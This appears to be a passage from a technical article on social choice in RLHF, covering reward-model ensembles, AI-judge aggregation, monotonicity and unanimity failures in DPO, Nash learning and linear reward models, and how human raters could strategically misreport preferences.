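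Halpern and colleagues therefore build ensembles one model at a time. The first model learns the raters' shares, and each later model learns the error that remains. After adding each model, they adjust the weights to reduce the error further. They tested this on four datasets with several judgements per pair, including one dataset that used scores from AI models instead of human raters. On new prompts, ensembles of two to four models matched the shares more closely than any single reward model could if it picked a side on each pair. The gains levelled off at about six models.

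This benchmark is less demanding than it sounds, because a pooled model also predicts win rates. In the running example, always siding with the majority gives an average squared error of 0.11, while the pooled model's predictions give 0.03. The experiments don't show that the ensembles beat such predictions. However, strong optimisation discards most of the information in the predicted win rates.

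The models in an ensemble may not correspond to real groups of people, because different groups can produce the same anonymous comparisons. Suppose half the raters rank three responses x, y, z from best to worst and the other half rank them z, y, x. Every pair splits 50–50. The same is true if half rank them y, x, z and the other half z, x, y, even though y is nobody's favourite in the first case and the favourite of half the raters in the second.

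An ensemble also does not determine which response the language model should give. Halpern and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a separate language model on each reward model. Developers could then show users several answers, let each user choose a model, or pick a model at random according to the weights. In the running example, a random pick would give A about 40% of the time and B about 60%. Combining the ensemble's rewards into one number would bring back the problem of scale.

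### Averaging and voting among AI judges

Several experiments from 2026 compare averaging with voting when the judges are language models. These experiments differ from pooling human preferences because a benchmark defines the correct answer. A judge that disagrees with the benchmark is wrong, whereas a human rater who prefers B to A may want something different.

In *EVOLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write criteria that help other models judge responses. Five small judge models used each set of criteria to score a better and a worse response. In one version, the reward for the criteria was mostly the average gap between the two scores. In another, it was the share of judges that scored the better response higher, with a penalty for disagreement among them.

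The researchers then gave the criteria to judges that had not taken part in training. One of these, OLMo-3-7B, reached 45.1% accuracy on RewardBench 2 and 46.2% on JudgeBench with the criteria trained on votes, compared with 38.3% and 38.0% with the criteria trained on average gaps. With Qwen3-8B, the vote-trained criteria scored higher by 2.3 points on RewardBench 2 and 0.6 on JudgeBench.

Voting may have helped by preventing a judge with widely spread scores from dominating. But the two versions also had different extra rewards, one for agreement and the other for correct formatting. The advantage of voting isn't consistent, since a third version that used average gaps and both extra rewards had the highest JudgeBench score with Qwen3-8B (66.1%) but the lowest with OLMo-3-7B (31.1%).

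Fan and colleagues found the opposite when they combined one judge's scores on many criteria. They compared averaging the raw scores, averaging after limiting very high and very low scores, counting the criteria the judge considered met, and combining the rankings from each criterion. The table shows the percentage of response sets each method ranked in exactly the right order.

| Judge and dataset | Raw average | Yes/no count | Fused rankings | Limited average |
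|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.3 | 31.4 | 66.0 | 77.2 |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.9 | 2.3 | 13.8 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.9 | 62.8 | 84.7 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 37.0 | 17.2 | 38.8 | 42.1 |

Counting yes and no answers ranked the responses poorly, partly because it produced many ties. The correct order was itself based on how many criteria each response actually met, so even when the goal is an approval count, a judge's degree of confidence can help estimate it. The count came much closer to the average at finding the best response. With the stronger judge on PointRubric, it succeeded 95.0% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the raw average. Fused rankings did about as well as averaging when using that judge, but worse when using the weaker one.

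Limiting extreme scores worked best on both datasets and also helped in training. When the researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B, its score on WritingBench, which grades writing from 10 to 100, rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with the raw average as the reward and to 52.2 with the limited average. The limited average is a compromise between averaging and voting, because it keeps moderate differences in strength but prevents any one criterion from outweighing all the others.

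Averaging judges' scores doesn't always improve on using the best judge alone. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a small language model to answer medical questions, using scores from one AI judge or the average from two. The trained model scored 0.296 on the HealthBench test with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, 0.338 with DeepSeek-V3.1, and 0.307 with the average of the two. The researchers didn't test voting, but ignoring the responses on which the two judges differed by more than 30% of the scale, about 5% of the total, raised the score to 0.347.

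Ignoring disputed responses makes sense if one of the judges must be wrong. Liu and colleagues warn that it could discard cases in which one judge notices a safety problem that the other misses. With human raters, it could remove the cases that pooling is meant to settle. In the running example, the highest and lowest values differ by 0.9 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C, so a 30% limit would exclude all three responses and leave nothing to train on.

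## Can more support for a response lower its chances?

Under some common training methods, ranking a response first can make the model less likely to give it, even though the rater presumably expects the opposite.

Support for a response can grow when an existing rater moves it up or when a new rater who favours it joins. A method is monotonic if moving a response up never lowers its chance. It satisfies involvement if adding a rater who puts a response first never lowers its chance, and adding one who puts it last never raises it. It satisfies unanimity if x gets a higher reward than y whenever every rater prefers x to y.

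Textbook Borda count has all three properties. Moving a response up gives it points and gives none to any other response. A new rater who ranks a response first gives it more points than they give any other, and one who ranks it last gives it none. If every rater prefers x to y, x outscores y, because each rater gives x a point for every response ranked below y and another for y itself.

In approval voting, moving a response up can only add approvals to it. A new rater who puts a response first approves it if they approve anything, and one who puts it last approves it only if they approve everything. If everyone prefers x to y, everyone who approves y also approves x, so x gets at least as many approvals as y. But the two can tie, as A and C would if all five raters in the running example approved all three responses, even though all five prefer A to C.

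These arguments are about points and marks, but a fine-tuned model gives probabilities. Holliday and colleagues prove which methods still satisfy monotonicity and involvement after fine-tuning. The table assumes that raters give complete rankings. DPO and Nash learning have no separate reward, so for them unanimity means x gains more than y relative to the reference model.

| Method | Monotonicity | Involvement | Unanimity |
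|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional Borda, fixed η | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approval, same reward for every mark | Yes | Yes | Ties possible |
| DPO | Yes | No | Yes, if each response has its own free score |
| Nash learning | Only if τ is large enough | No | Yes |

### How a first place can hurt under DPO

DPO is monotone because changing one comparison in x's favour never shrinks the fitted reward gap between x and any rival. But a new rater who ranks x first adds several comparisons at once, including some between x's rivals, and these can help one rival more than the first place helps x.

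Suppose a sixth rater joins the running example and ranks A first, C second and B last.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda points, five raters | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Borda points, six raters | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Average win rate, five raters | 70% | 60% | 20% |
| Average win rate, six raters | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Fitted reward, five raters | 1.55 | 1.24 | 0 |
| Fitted reward, six raters | 1.51 | 0.76 | 0 |

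A's reward lead over C falls from 1.55 to 1.51, even though the new rater prefers A to everything else. A and C both gain five percentage points in average win rate, but in the Bradley–Terry model a rise from 20% to 25% increases the reward more than a rise from 70% to 75%.

If the reference model gives the three responses equal probability, this doesn't lower A's probability, because A's main rival is B and A gains a lot relative to B. The drop matters when C is the main rival. Suppose the reference model gives C almost all the probability, A about one five-millionth as much, and B practically none. With β = 0.1, adding a rater who likes A best then lowers A's probability from 51% to 43%.

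Such lopsided reference probabilities are common for complete responses. A language model builds a response piece by piece, and the response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. Two sensible answers to the same prompt can therefore differ in probability by a factor of billions.

Holliday and colleagues prove that DPO can violate involvement at every value of β, using a similar example in which a fourth rater joins three others. Reversing all the rankings gives the opposite violation, in which a new rater who puts a response last makes it more likely.

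Proportional Borda avoids the problem by counting total points. In the example, A's lead over C grows from 5 points to 6, and the odds grow with it. This holds only if η is fixed. Offline IPO divides by the number of raters, so it depends on the average lead, and a new rater who places A only just above C can lower that average. In the example, the average lead stays the same.

The logistic approval reward, which is the log-odds of the approval share, has the same weakness as DPO. Suppose 8 of 10 raters approve x and 2 of the 10 approve y. With equal reference probabilities and β = 1, the odds of x over y are (8/2) / (2/8), or 16 to 1. If a new rater likes x best but approves both, the odds fall to (9/2) / (3/8), or 12 to 1, because one more approval makes more difference to a response that had only two. If each approval added a fixed amount of reward instead, the odds would stay the same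 when the new rater approved both.

### How moving up can hurt under Nash learning

Nash learning can violate monotonicity as well. The trained model satisfies

new probability of y ∝ (reference probability of y) × exp(M(y) / (2τ)),

where M(y) is y's average margin against a response drawn from the trained model itself. The margin of y over z is the share of raters who prefer y minus the share who prefer z. The model's probabilities appear on both sides, so improving one response changes the opposition that every response faces.

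The effect is easiest to see when majorities form a cycle and there is no penalty for moving away from the reference model. Suppose five raters rank three responses. Two rank them A, B, C, and the other three rank them B, C, A; C, A, B; and C, B, A. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by three to two, so the model gives each response a third of the time. If the rater who ranked them C, B, A then moves A above B, A beats B by four to one. The probabilities of A and B each drop from 33% to 20%, and C's rises to 60%.

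If the probabilities stayed the same, a rival model that always gave A would now beat the trained model on average, because A beats B by more than it loses to C. The trained model must not lose on average to any rival, so it has to give C more often. In a three-way cycle like this one, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

With a penalty, this can happen even without a cycle. Suppose every rater ranks z last and most prefer x to y. Part of x's advantage over z comes from beating y. If x's margin over y grows, the model gives y less often. Beating y then adds less to x's advantage, so x's probability can fall relative to z's.

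A large enough τ prevents such reversals by keeping the model close to its reference. The indirect effect is never stronger than the direct one if

(1 / (2τ)) × (K / 4) ≤ 1, that is, τ ≥ K/8,

where K is the largest possible size of margin(x over y) + margin(y over z) − margin(x over z). For one rater with a complete ranking, this sum is always 1 or −1, so K = 1. If different raters judge different pairs, it can reach 3. Holliday and colleagues prove that these thresholds are exact. Nash learning is monotone for all complete rankings if and only if τ is at least 1/8, and for arbitrary sets of comparisons if and only if τ is at least 3/8. The paper that introduced Nash learning from human feedback tried values from 0.005 to 0.02 and reported results at 0.008, about a sixteenth of the lower threshold.

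Raising τ that far limits how much training can change the odds between two responses. Their margins differ by at most 2, so with τ = 1/8 the odds can change by a factor of at most e^8, or about 3,000. If the reference model prefers one response by a factor of a billion, the raters can't reverse that preference even if they all prefer the other one.

Involvement fails for every value of τ. In the proof, two raters both rank four responses in the order a, c, b, d, and a third rater then joins with the order a, d, b, c. All three put a first, yet its probability falls. The third ranking makes the order of the other three responses less clear, and their combined probability is then higher than when one of them was clearly the best.

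### The CoVal study

Holliday and colleagues looked for these failures in CoVal. They took reference probabilities from Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral Nemo, calculated the ideal result of training on each set of rankings, and recalculated it after removing a rater or moving a response in one rater's ranking. These are some of the largest changes they report, with β = 0.1 for DPO and τ = 0.01 for Nash learning.

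| Method | What one rater does | Reference probabilities | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Joins and ranks the response first | Mistral Nemo | 87% | 27% |
| DPO | Joins and ranks it last | Qwen2.5 | 7% | 99.9% |
| Nash learning | Moves it up | Equal | 73% | 53% |
| Nash learning | Joins and ranks it first | Equal | 23% | 4% |
| Nash learning | Joins and ranks it last | Equal | 4% | 21% |

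In the first case, Mistral Nemo initially gave the response a probability of about 1 in 77 trillion relative to the other three. The raters' preferences raised that to 87%, but adding one more rater who liked the response lowered it. With β = 0.1, a fall of 0.3 in a reward gap is enough to cause such a drop.

The reverse happened in the second case. Qwen2.5 gave the response nearly all the probability, and the raters' rankings lowered that to 7%. Adding a rater who ranked the response last restored its original probability.

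To measure how common such cases are, the researchers first identified which sets of rankings are sensitive, meaning that changing or removing one rater's ranking shifts the probability of a relevant response by at least one percentage point. Most sets aren't sensitive, often because the reference model strongly favours one response. The next table counts the sensitive sets with a violation of at least one percentage point.

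| Violation | Mistral Nemo | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involvement, DPO | 22 of 158 (13.9%) | 16 of 105 (15.2%) | 21 of 107 (19.6%) |
| Involvement, Nash learning | 15 of 148 (10.1%) | 6 of 110 (5.5%) | 5 of 123 (4.1%) |
| Monotonicity, Nash learning | 14 of 211 (6.6%) | 8 of 171 (4.7%) | 6 of 172 (3.5%) |

These numbers are much smaller as a share of all the data. DPO violates involvement in 1.2% to 1.7% of the 1,320 sets for which its loss has a minimum, and each kind of violation under Nash learning occurs in at most 1.1% of all 1,399 sets. The typical violation moves a probability by 5 to 10 percentage points, so the cases in the first table are exceptional.

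The violation rate depends heavily on the settings. DPO's rate among sensitive sets peaks at 22%, for Qwen2.5 with β = 0.5, and is close to zero with β = 0.005. Under Nash learning, monotonicity violations disappear from CoVal at τ = 0.05, well below the value of 1/8 that guarantees there are none. With equal reference probabilities, the DPO violations become negligible, in line with the running example, but Nash learning still produces large ones.

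All these figures come from formulas, so the researchers checked them by fine-tuning. They trained 520 small add-ons to the model's weights, one for each set of rankings that should noticeably change a model under DPO. The formula predicted 67 involvement violations, and 65 of them appeared in the trained models.

This check is convincing for training on one prompt at a time. When the researchers trained a single add-on for Qwen2.5 on 154 sets at once, its probabilities were further from the formula's. Real training uses many more prompts, and it is unknown how many violations would remain there. Practical Nash training also followed its formula less closely. It sometimes favoured a response that was likely from the start over one with strong support from the raters, and the researchers couldn't fix this by changing the training settings.

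With Nash learning, the result can also depend on the order in which support arrives, which matters for developers who train in stages. The researchers split the raters for one prompt into two batches and applied the formula to one batch after the other. Depending on which batch came first, the model ended up almost always giving one response or almost always giving another. With τ = 0.01, at least 18% of all sets could be split so that the order mattered, and the median effect on those sets was at least 35 percentage points. With DPO and proportional Borda, the order makes no difference, because each batch multiplies the probabilities by factors that depend only on that batch.

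### When the reward contradicts every rater

DPO and ordinary reward models respect unanimity when they follow the Borda order, but the shared parameters of a real reward model can break this guarantee. Halpern and colleagues explain that training on each comparison encourages both the right order and a wide gap, and widening the gap for one pair can reverse the order of another.

To see how, suppose a deliberately crude reward model has only one feature, how firmly a response is worded, and the reward is this feature multiplied by a weight. In the running example, the balanced answer A scores 0 for firmness, the refusal C scores 1, and the one-sided answer B scores 10. Three of the five raters prefer B to both A and C, and B is 10 points firmer than A and 9 points firmer than C. All five prefer A to C, but A is only 1 point less firm than C.

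The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest with a weight of about 0.03, which gives rewards of 0 for A, 0.03 for C and 0.31 for B. With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, the fine-tuned model refuses 5.5% of the time and gives the balanced answer 4.1% of the time, although every rater prefers the balanced answer to the refusal.

Adding the missing features can help, since no weight on firmness alone can reproduce the ranking B, A, C, but it isn't always enough. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that unanimity can fail even when the features can express every rater's ranking exactly. They studied linear reward models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. A reward model is linear in this sense if it keeps a language model's internal features fixed and trains only the last layer. The theorem covers the Bradley–Terry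 loss and other common convex losses, and assumes that developers have complete rankings from every rater.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a simpler geometric example with one rater. Each response has two features, and the numbers here are illustrative.

| Response | Features | Value to the rater (0.5 × first + second) | Fitted reward |
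|---|---|---|---|
| x | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| y | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| z | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The squares of the reward model's two weights must add up to 1. The rater ranks response x first, z second and y third. Two of the three comparisons involve x, which is far from the others along the first feature, so a heavy weight on that feature lowers the loss most. The weights with the lowest loss are about 1.00 and 0.06, and they put z below y. The rater's own weights, scaled so that their squares add up to 1, would match the whole ranking but give a higher loss.

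When the weights are limited, fitting some pairs more closely leaves less room to fit others, and pairs that lie far apart in the features have the most influence. Developers often impose such a limit by penalising large weights. Disagreement among raters has a similar effect without any penalty, because a wide reward gap between two disputed responses is a poor fit for the raters who prefer the lower-scoring one. Ge and colleagues' construction relies on this effect. It has three responses that two groups rank in opposite orders, plus a near-copy of each. The disputed comparisons largely determine the weights. Both groups prefer one of the copies to its original, but its position in the features means that the fitted weights give it a lower reward.

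The same examples also violate majority consistency. Under this requirement, if the majority's preferences between pairs of responses form a ranking that the reward model can express, the reward must match that ranking.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and limited weights. But their counterexamples grow with the model, and the one for a polynomial of degree 10 uses 112 carefully placed responses. Halpern and colleagues also point out that in large reward models the features are usually trained too. The theorems therefore don't show how often such models contradict all their raters in practice.

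### Ways to restore unanimity

Replacing the raters' judgements on each pair with a majority label restores majority consistency but not unanimity. Ge and colleagues prove that no linear rule that uses only the winner of each majority contest can satisfy unanimity. When the features force the reward to go against at least one majority, the winners alone don't show which majority is unanimous.

Their own rule uses that extra information and fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the responses that some set of weights could put there while keeping every unanimous pair in the right order, and picks the one with the most majority wins. The rule satisfies unanimity and majority consistency. The winner also stays first if a rater moves it up in their ranking, although this is weaker than monotonicity for every response.

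The rule ranks responses but doesn't set the gaps between their rewards. Many sets of weights can produce the same ranking, so developers would still have to choose the gaps. The rule also requires a set of weights that matches the raters' preference on every pair where they all agree, and real raters' preferences may not fit the features that neatly.

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the ordinary loss and change the data. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, linear rewards satisfy unanimity if the differences between compared responses have equal length and point in all directions equally often, so that no direction dominates the fit. The guarantee extends to pairs absent from the data, but majority consistency can still fail. Developers can't sample text this evenly, though they might come closer by giving less weight to comparisons in overrepresented directions.

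Another repair adds a correction to each response's linear reward. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) look for the smallest total correction that puts every unanimous pair in the right order, along with as many majority preferences as they can keep after breaking any cycles. Such a correction always exists, and its size indicates how badly the features fit the raters' preferences.

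Only responses in the training data have corrections, so new responses rely on the linear part. The researchers therefore developed a second version that also penalizes the linear part for pairs it gets wrong. They tested it on data from the Habermas Machine, a project in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. The figures are the percentages of pairs that the linear part misordered.

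| Pairs | Ordinary Bradley–Terry | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2.24 | 0.44 |
| Majority but not unanimous | 22.71 | 1.72 |
| All | 17.51 | 1.39 |

The drop in unanimity violations is a clear improvement, and it shows that these violations occur with real rankings and text features. The majority figures are harder to judge because Bradley–Terry training aims at the Borda order, so some of its departures from majority preferences may be due to the voting rule rather than the limited features. The researchers also scored each method on the comparisons used to fit it, so the results are weak evidence of how well the rewards carry over to new responses.

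### Do rare violations matter?

Holliday and colleagues quote two reactions to such violations from the literature on elections. One is that a violation is a serious problem only if it happens often enough. The other is that a violation casts doubt on the principle behind the method, and therefore on all its results. Holliday and colleagues don't go that far about DPO or Nash learning, but they think the violations should make people more humble about how well these methods reflect human preferences.

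For involvement, the overall rate of 1% to 2% somewhat understates the problem, because it includes prompts where the rater has no influence and so can't be treated perversely. The rate among sensitive sets is a fairer measure, and for DPO at its default setting it is 14% to 20%. In those cases, a rater who took part in good faith would have done better to stay away, and a rater who knew this could exploit it.

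However, the harm may not build up as more people join. In the running example, the first new rater with the ranking A, C, B lowers A's lead over C from 1.55 to 1.51. A second raises it to 1.53 and a third to 1.57, above where it started. A group with a shared view may therefore help its preferred response even where a single member would hurt it. This is only one example, and the CoVal study tested single raters rather than groups.

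Whether a fix is worthwhile also depends on its drawbacks. Borda-IPO restores involvement, and developers who collect about the same number of rankings for every prompt lose little by switching to it. The decision is harder with Nash learning. The main reason to use it is its good guarantee on average utility, but a τ large enough to ensure monotonicity may leave the raters with too little influence over the model.

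Unanimity failures are harder to excuse, because nobody gains from them. Halpern and colleagues accept that perfect agreement is unlikely in practice, but argue that a method that violates unanimity ignores the strongest possible signal of consensus. Agreement is less unusual in small groups. Judging from the Habermas Machine figures, all five people who ranked the responses agreed on about a quarter of the scored pairs.

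Hollender and Kraiczy suggest that agreement is also common when the "raters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A failure then means that a response can get a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less harmful. This hardly matters if the two responses are near-copies, as in the formal constructions. It matters much more when the reward model treats two responses as similar but they differ in something people care about, as the balanced answer and the refusal do in the firmness example.

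## How can a rater gain by misreporting, and how far can a few raters shift the model?

In the running example, A wins the Borda count by one point, although three of the five raters rank B first. Those three can make B win by keeping it first and misreporting how they rank A and C.

### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem proves

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that people can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under almost any voting rule. Their theorem covers rules that take a ranking from each person and pick one winner. When at least three options can win, the only such rule under which nobody can ever gain by misreporting is a dictatorship, in which one fixed person's favourite always wins.

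Suppose a rule is strategyproof, and the winner switches from A to B when one rater changes their ranking. The old ranking must have put A above B, because otherwise the rater would have gained by making the change. The new ranking must put B above A, because otherwise someone who honestly held it would gain by reporting the old one. So a rater can switch the winner from A to B only by reversing their order of those two, and moving a third response, C, isn't enough. With three or more possible winners, only a dictatorship meets this condition for every set of rankings. Borda count doesn't, because A's lead over B depends on how many responses each rater places between them.

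The theorem guarantees that for some set of rankings, at least one rater can gain by misreporting. It doesn't show that such sets are common, that a rater could recognise one, or that misreporting would do much harm. The theorem also doesn't apply when only two options can win, and a simple majority vote between two responses is strategyproof. This only partly protects datasets with two responses per prompt, because a reward model also applies what it learns from one prompt to others.

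A fine-tuned model gives probabilities instead of picking a winner, so Gibbard's later theorem, which covers rules that use chance, is more relevant. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies it to RLHF. Under this theorem, a strategyproof rule must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules that only choose between two fixed options. Random dictatorship, the main example in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), is one such lottery, and its resistance to misreporting comes with a drawback.

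### Burying a rival

Burying means ranking a strong rival below its honest place to help one's favourite. The honest ranking of the three raters who favour B is B, A, C. Each one who instead reports B, C, A takes a point from A and gives it to C. The probabilities below assume equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1.

| Raters who bury A | Borda scores (A, B, C) | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
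|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7, 6, 2 | 95% | 5% | Almost 0 |
| One | 6, 6, 3 | 50% | 50% | 0.01% |
| Two | 5, 6, 4 | 6% | 93% | 0.4% |
| Three | 4, 6, 5 | 0.4% | 93% | 6% |

When two raters bury A by ranking it below C, A's win rate against C drops from 100% to 60%. A's fitted reward goes from 0.31 above B's to 0.27 below it. If a third rater also buries A, B's probability does not increase, and C becomes the runner-up even though these raters like it least.

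In an election, a single burier would only force a tie. In fine-tuning, the tie is valuable because it raises B's probability from 5% to 50%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warned of this kind of incentive when they applied the Borda theorem to RLHF.

The less a rater values A, the more they can gain by burying it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes a measure called regret, which designers of automated auctions use. It is the most one participant could gain by misreporting while everyone else's reports stay the same. Suppose a rater values B at 1 and C at 0. If they value A at 0.1, being the only one to bury A raises the average value they get from the model from 0.14 to 0.55, a regret of 0.41. If they value A at 0.9, the average rises only from 0.90 to 0.95.

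Weaker optimisation reduces what a rater gains by burying an option and can turn the gain into a loss. With β = 1, one rater burying A changes the probabilities of A, B and C from 51%, 38% and 11% to 41%, 41% and 18%. The rater who values A at 0.9 now loses by burying it, because C's probability rises more than B's. A small β therefore gives raters more reason to misreport than a large one.

Burying can also backfire badly if both sides try it. Suppose five other raters judge the same responses. Two rank them A, B, C; two rank them B, A, C; and one ranks them C, A, B.

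| Who buries their main rival | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| B's two supporters | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| A's two supporters | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| All four | 5 | 4 | 6 |

If all four bury, C wins, even though each of them would rank it last if they reported honestly. With β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the fine-tuned model would then decline to answer 93% of the time.

Switching to the Copeland rule doesn't remove the incentive. In this second group, A is the Condorcet winner when everyone ranks honestly. If B's two supporters bury A, C beats A by three to two, while A still beats B and B still beats C. The majorities form a cycle and all three responses tie. A supporter of B who values A less than half as much as B would prefer an equal chance of all three to A for certain. In the original group, the two raters who favour A can't stop B from winning under the Copeland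 rule, because they already rank B last and the other three outvote them.

### Withholding approval

With approval voting, a rater can help their favourite by not marking a rival they find acceptable. Suppose two of the three raters who favour B also find A acceptable. If both mark A, it beats B by four marks to three. If one of them withholds that mark, the two responses tie, and if both do, B wins by three to two.

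These ballots are still sincere, since nobody has marked one response and left out another that they like better. A rater who knows everyone else's marks can always get the best result available to them with a sincere ballot. Let w be the best response that they could cause to win, with ties settled by a fixed order. They can mark w and everything they like better, and leave out the rest. This helps w against worse responses as much as a single ballot can. Nothing they like better can win, because w is the best they can get, so w wins.

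Under Borda count, the raters who bury A must falsely claim to prefer C to A, so a reward model trained on their comparisons learns something untrue about C. Under approval voting, withholding a mark from A lowers A's approval share but gives C no extra marks. In the second group of five, if all the raters mark only their favourites, A and B get two marks each and C gets one. C therefore loses, whereas under Borda count it wins when all four supporters of A and B bury. Approval voting doesn't rule out a win for C, though, since C would beat both A and B if it had three supporters instead of one.

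Under approval voting, a rater can't gain by misreporting if they see every response as either good or bad and don't care which good response wins. Approving a response can only help that response, so approving a good one either leaves the winner unchanged or makes a good response win, while approving a bad one can only help a bad response. The rater therefore can't do better than approve all the good responses and no others, whatever anyone else does. This classical result doesn't contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, because the theorem allows people to hold any ranking, not just a division into good and bad.

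The result carries over to fine-tuning if each response's score can change independently of the others. Approving a good response then raises only that response's reward, which raises the total probability of good responses. For a question with a clear standard, such as whether an answer contains a factual error, many raters may really think in two categories. The raters in the universal basic income example don't, since those who accept A still prefer B.

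### Exaggerating when rewards are averaged

If developers add up separate reward models, raters can gain by exaggerating how much they care. With the values used earlier to compare pooling and averaging, B beats A by 3 to 2.3. One of the two raters who favour A can reverse this by multiplying their own rewards by 1.8, which raises A's total to 3.1.

Raters who only compare responses can exaggerate too, by choosing more consistently than they honestly would. With η = 4.6, this rater would have to pick A over B in about 99.97% of comparisons instead of 99%, so always picking A is enough if there are enough comparisons.

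If every rater always gives the same answer when comparing the same two options, averaging can give the same order as Borda count. In the example, A would then win, so the three raters who favour B would be worse off if they answered this way too.

A fixed grading scale limits how much one rater can exaggerate but doesn't prevent exaggeration. If the three raters who favour B honestly grade A at 0.9 out of 1, A wins by 4.7 to 3. If two of them grade A at 0 instead, B wins by 3 to 2.9, and the average value that raters get falls from 0.94 to 0.60. Raters who push every grade to the top or bottom of the scale are in effect casting approval ballots.

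Raters can also gain by inventing dislikes. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example with two raters and two features. Response x has 0.5 of each feature, and y has 0.75 of the first and none of the second. One rater cares only about the first feature and the other only about the second, so if both report honestly, x wins by a total of 1 to 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, x's total falls to 0.5 and y wins. The winning response's true value to the first rater rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

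The same lie can manipulate a max-min method, which protects whichever rater is worst off. If the second rater values both features at one half, honest reports again lead to x. After the lie, x seems worthless to the first rater, so the method chooses y.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a single strategic rater can make a model learned with Pessimistic Social Welfare almost arbitrarily bad. This method adds up separate rewards, using a cautious estimate where the data leave doubt.

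| | Response x | Response y |
|---|---|---|
| True value to each of four honest raters | About 0.25 | 0 |
| True value to the strategic rater | 0 | 0.01 |
| True total | About 1 | 0.01 |
| Total after the lie | 0.99990 | 0.99995 |

Response y also has a feature that nobody cares about. The strategic rater claims to care only about this feature, and as strongly as the method allows. Response y then wins narrowly, and the group loses 99% of the value it could have had. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller number can bring the loss arbitrarily close to 100%.

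The example depends on unequal scales. The method allows every rater the same maximum strength, but each honest rater uses only a quarter of it. If developers first rescaled everyone's reward to the same overall strength, x would win by about four to one even after the lie. The proof also assumes unlimited data from every rater. The result is a good reason to control the scale of rewards before adding them up, but it doesn't mean that one person could ruin a typical pooled reward model.

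### What a rater has to know and control

To lie successfully, a rater needs some knowledge of the other raters' preferences. In the running example, B's supporters must know that A is the main rival and that C is too weak to win. The raters in the second group who all buried their rivals would also have needed to know each other's plans. Developers don't normally show raters how others have judged a response, but a rater who knows public opinion on a political question may be able to guess.

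The rater must also see the right pair. With DPO or ordinary pooled training, lying about B versus A or B versus C can't make B more likely, because these methods are monotone when each response has its own score. Only lying about A versus C can help. If developers show each rater one of the three pairs at random, two-thirds of B's supporters have no opportunity to bury A. CoVal's raters had much more freedom to misreport, because they ranked all four responses to a prompt.

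Developers can unintentionally give some raters more influence than others. *Aggregation* points out that when different groups judge different pairs, the effective Borda scores depend on who judges what. In the running example, if only B's supporters compared A with C, they alone would determine the win rate between those two.

Even a rater who sees the right pair can't easily predict how a false ranking will affect other responses. The crude reward model in the earlier example scores answers only by how firmly they are worded. When two raters falsely rank A below the slightly firmer refusal, B's reward lead over A grows from 0.31 to 0.40. But the model now gives more reward to firm wording on every prompt, including those where the same raters might want a balanced answer. A neural network has far more features, so a false preference for a refusal could encourage refusals on other prompts.

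A lone rater who knows the other Borda scores can easily work out the best lie for a single response list. They put their favourite first, then give the most remaining points to the weakest rivals and the fewest to the strongest. Computer scientists proved in 2011 that the same problem is NP-hard for two raters working together, but this gives little protection in practice because the result concerns long lists. With four responses, each rater has 24 possible rankings, and a computer can check all 576 combinations for two raters immediately.

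One lie is less likely to decide the winner in a larger group. If n raters ranked three responses at random, two Borda scores would typically differ by about √(2n) points, which is 3 points for five raters and 32 for five hundred. A rater who buries the leader closes the gap by only one point, so among five hundred raters it would typically take a few dozen working together to change the winner. Real preferences aren't random, and a clear lead is harder to overturn. If the running example had five hundred raters instead of five, in the same proportions, A would lead B by 700 points to 600, and more than a hundred of B's supporters, over a fifth of all raters, would have to bury A.

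Fine-tuning differs from an election because the model's probabilities can change even when the winner doesn't. In that group of five hundred, one burier reduces the reward gap by about 0.003, which raises the odds of B over A by about 3% when β = 0.1. No single rater has much influence, but each still has a small incentive to lie.

The CoVal study gives a rough idea of how often one rater matters with real rankings. Under DPO at its default setting, about 8% to 12% of the usable sets were sensitive to whether one rater took part. Holliday and colleagues tested honest rankings, so a rater who chose a lie well could affect more prompts.

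### Evidence from chatbot leaderboards

Public leaderboards give the best measurements of how many dishonest votes it takes to change a Bradley–Terry ranking. On Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, sees responses from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site fits Bradley–Terry scores to these votes, so the scores resemble pooled rewards, except that each score is for a whole model instead of one response.

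A high rank is good publicity, and people also bet on the results. Struct lists a prediction market with $182,000 in trades on whether Meta would have the highest Arena score at the end of 2025.

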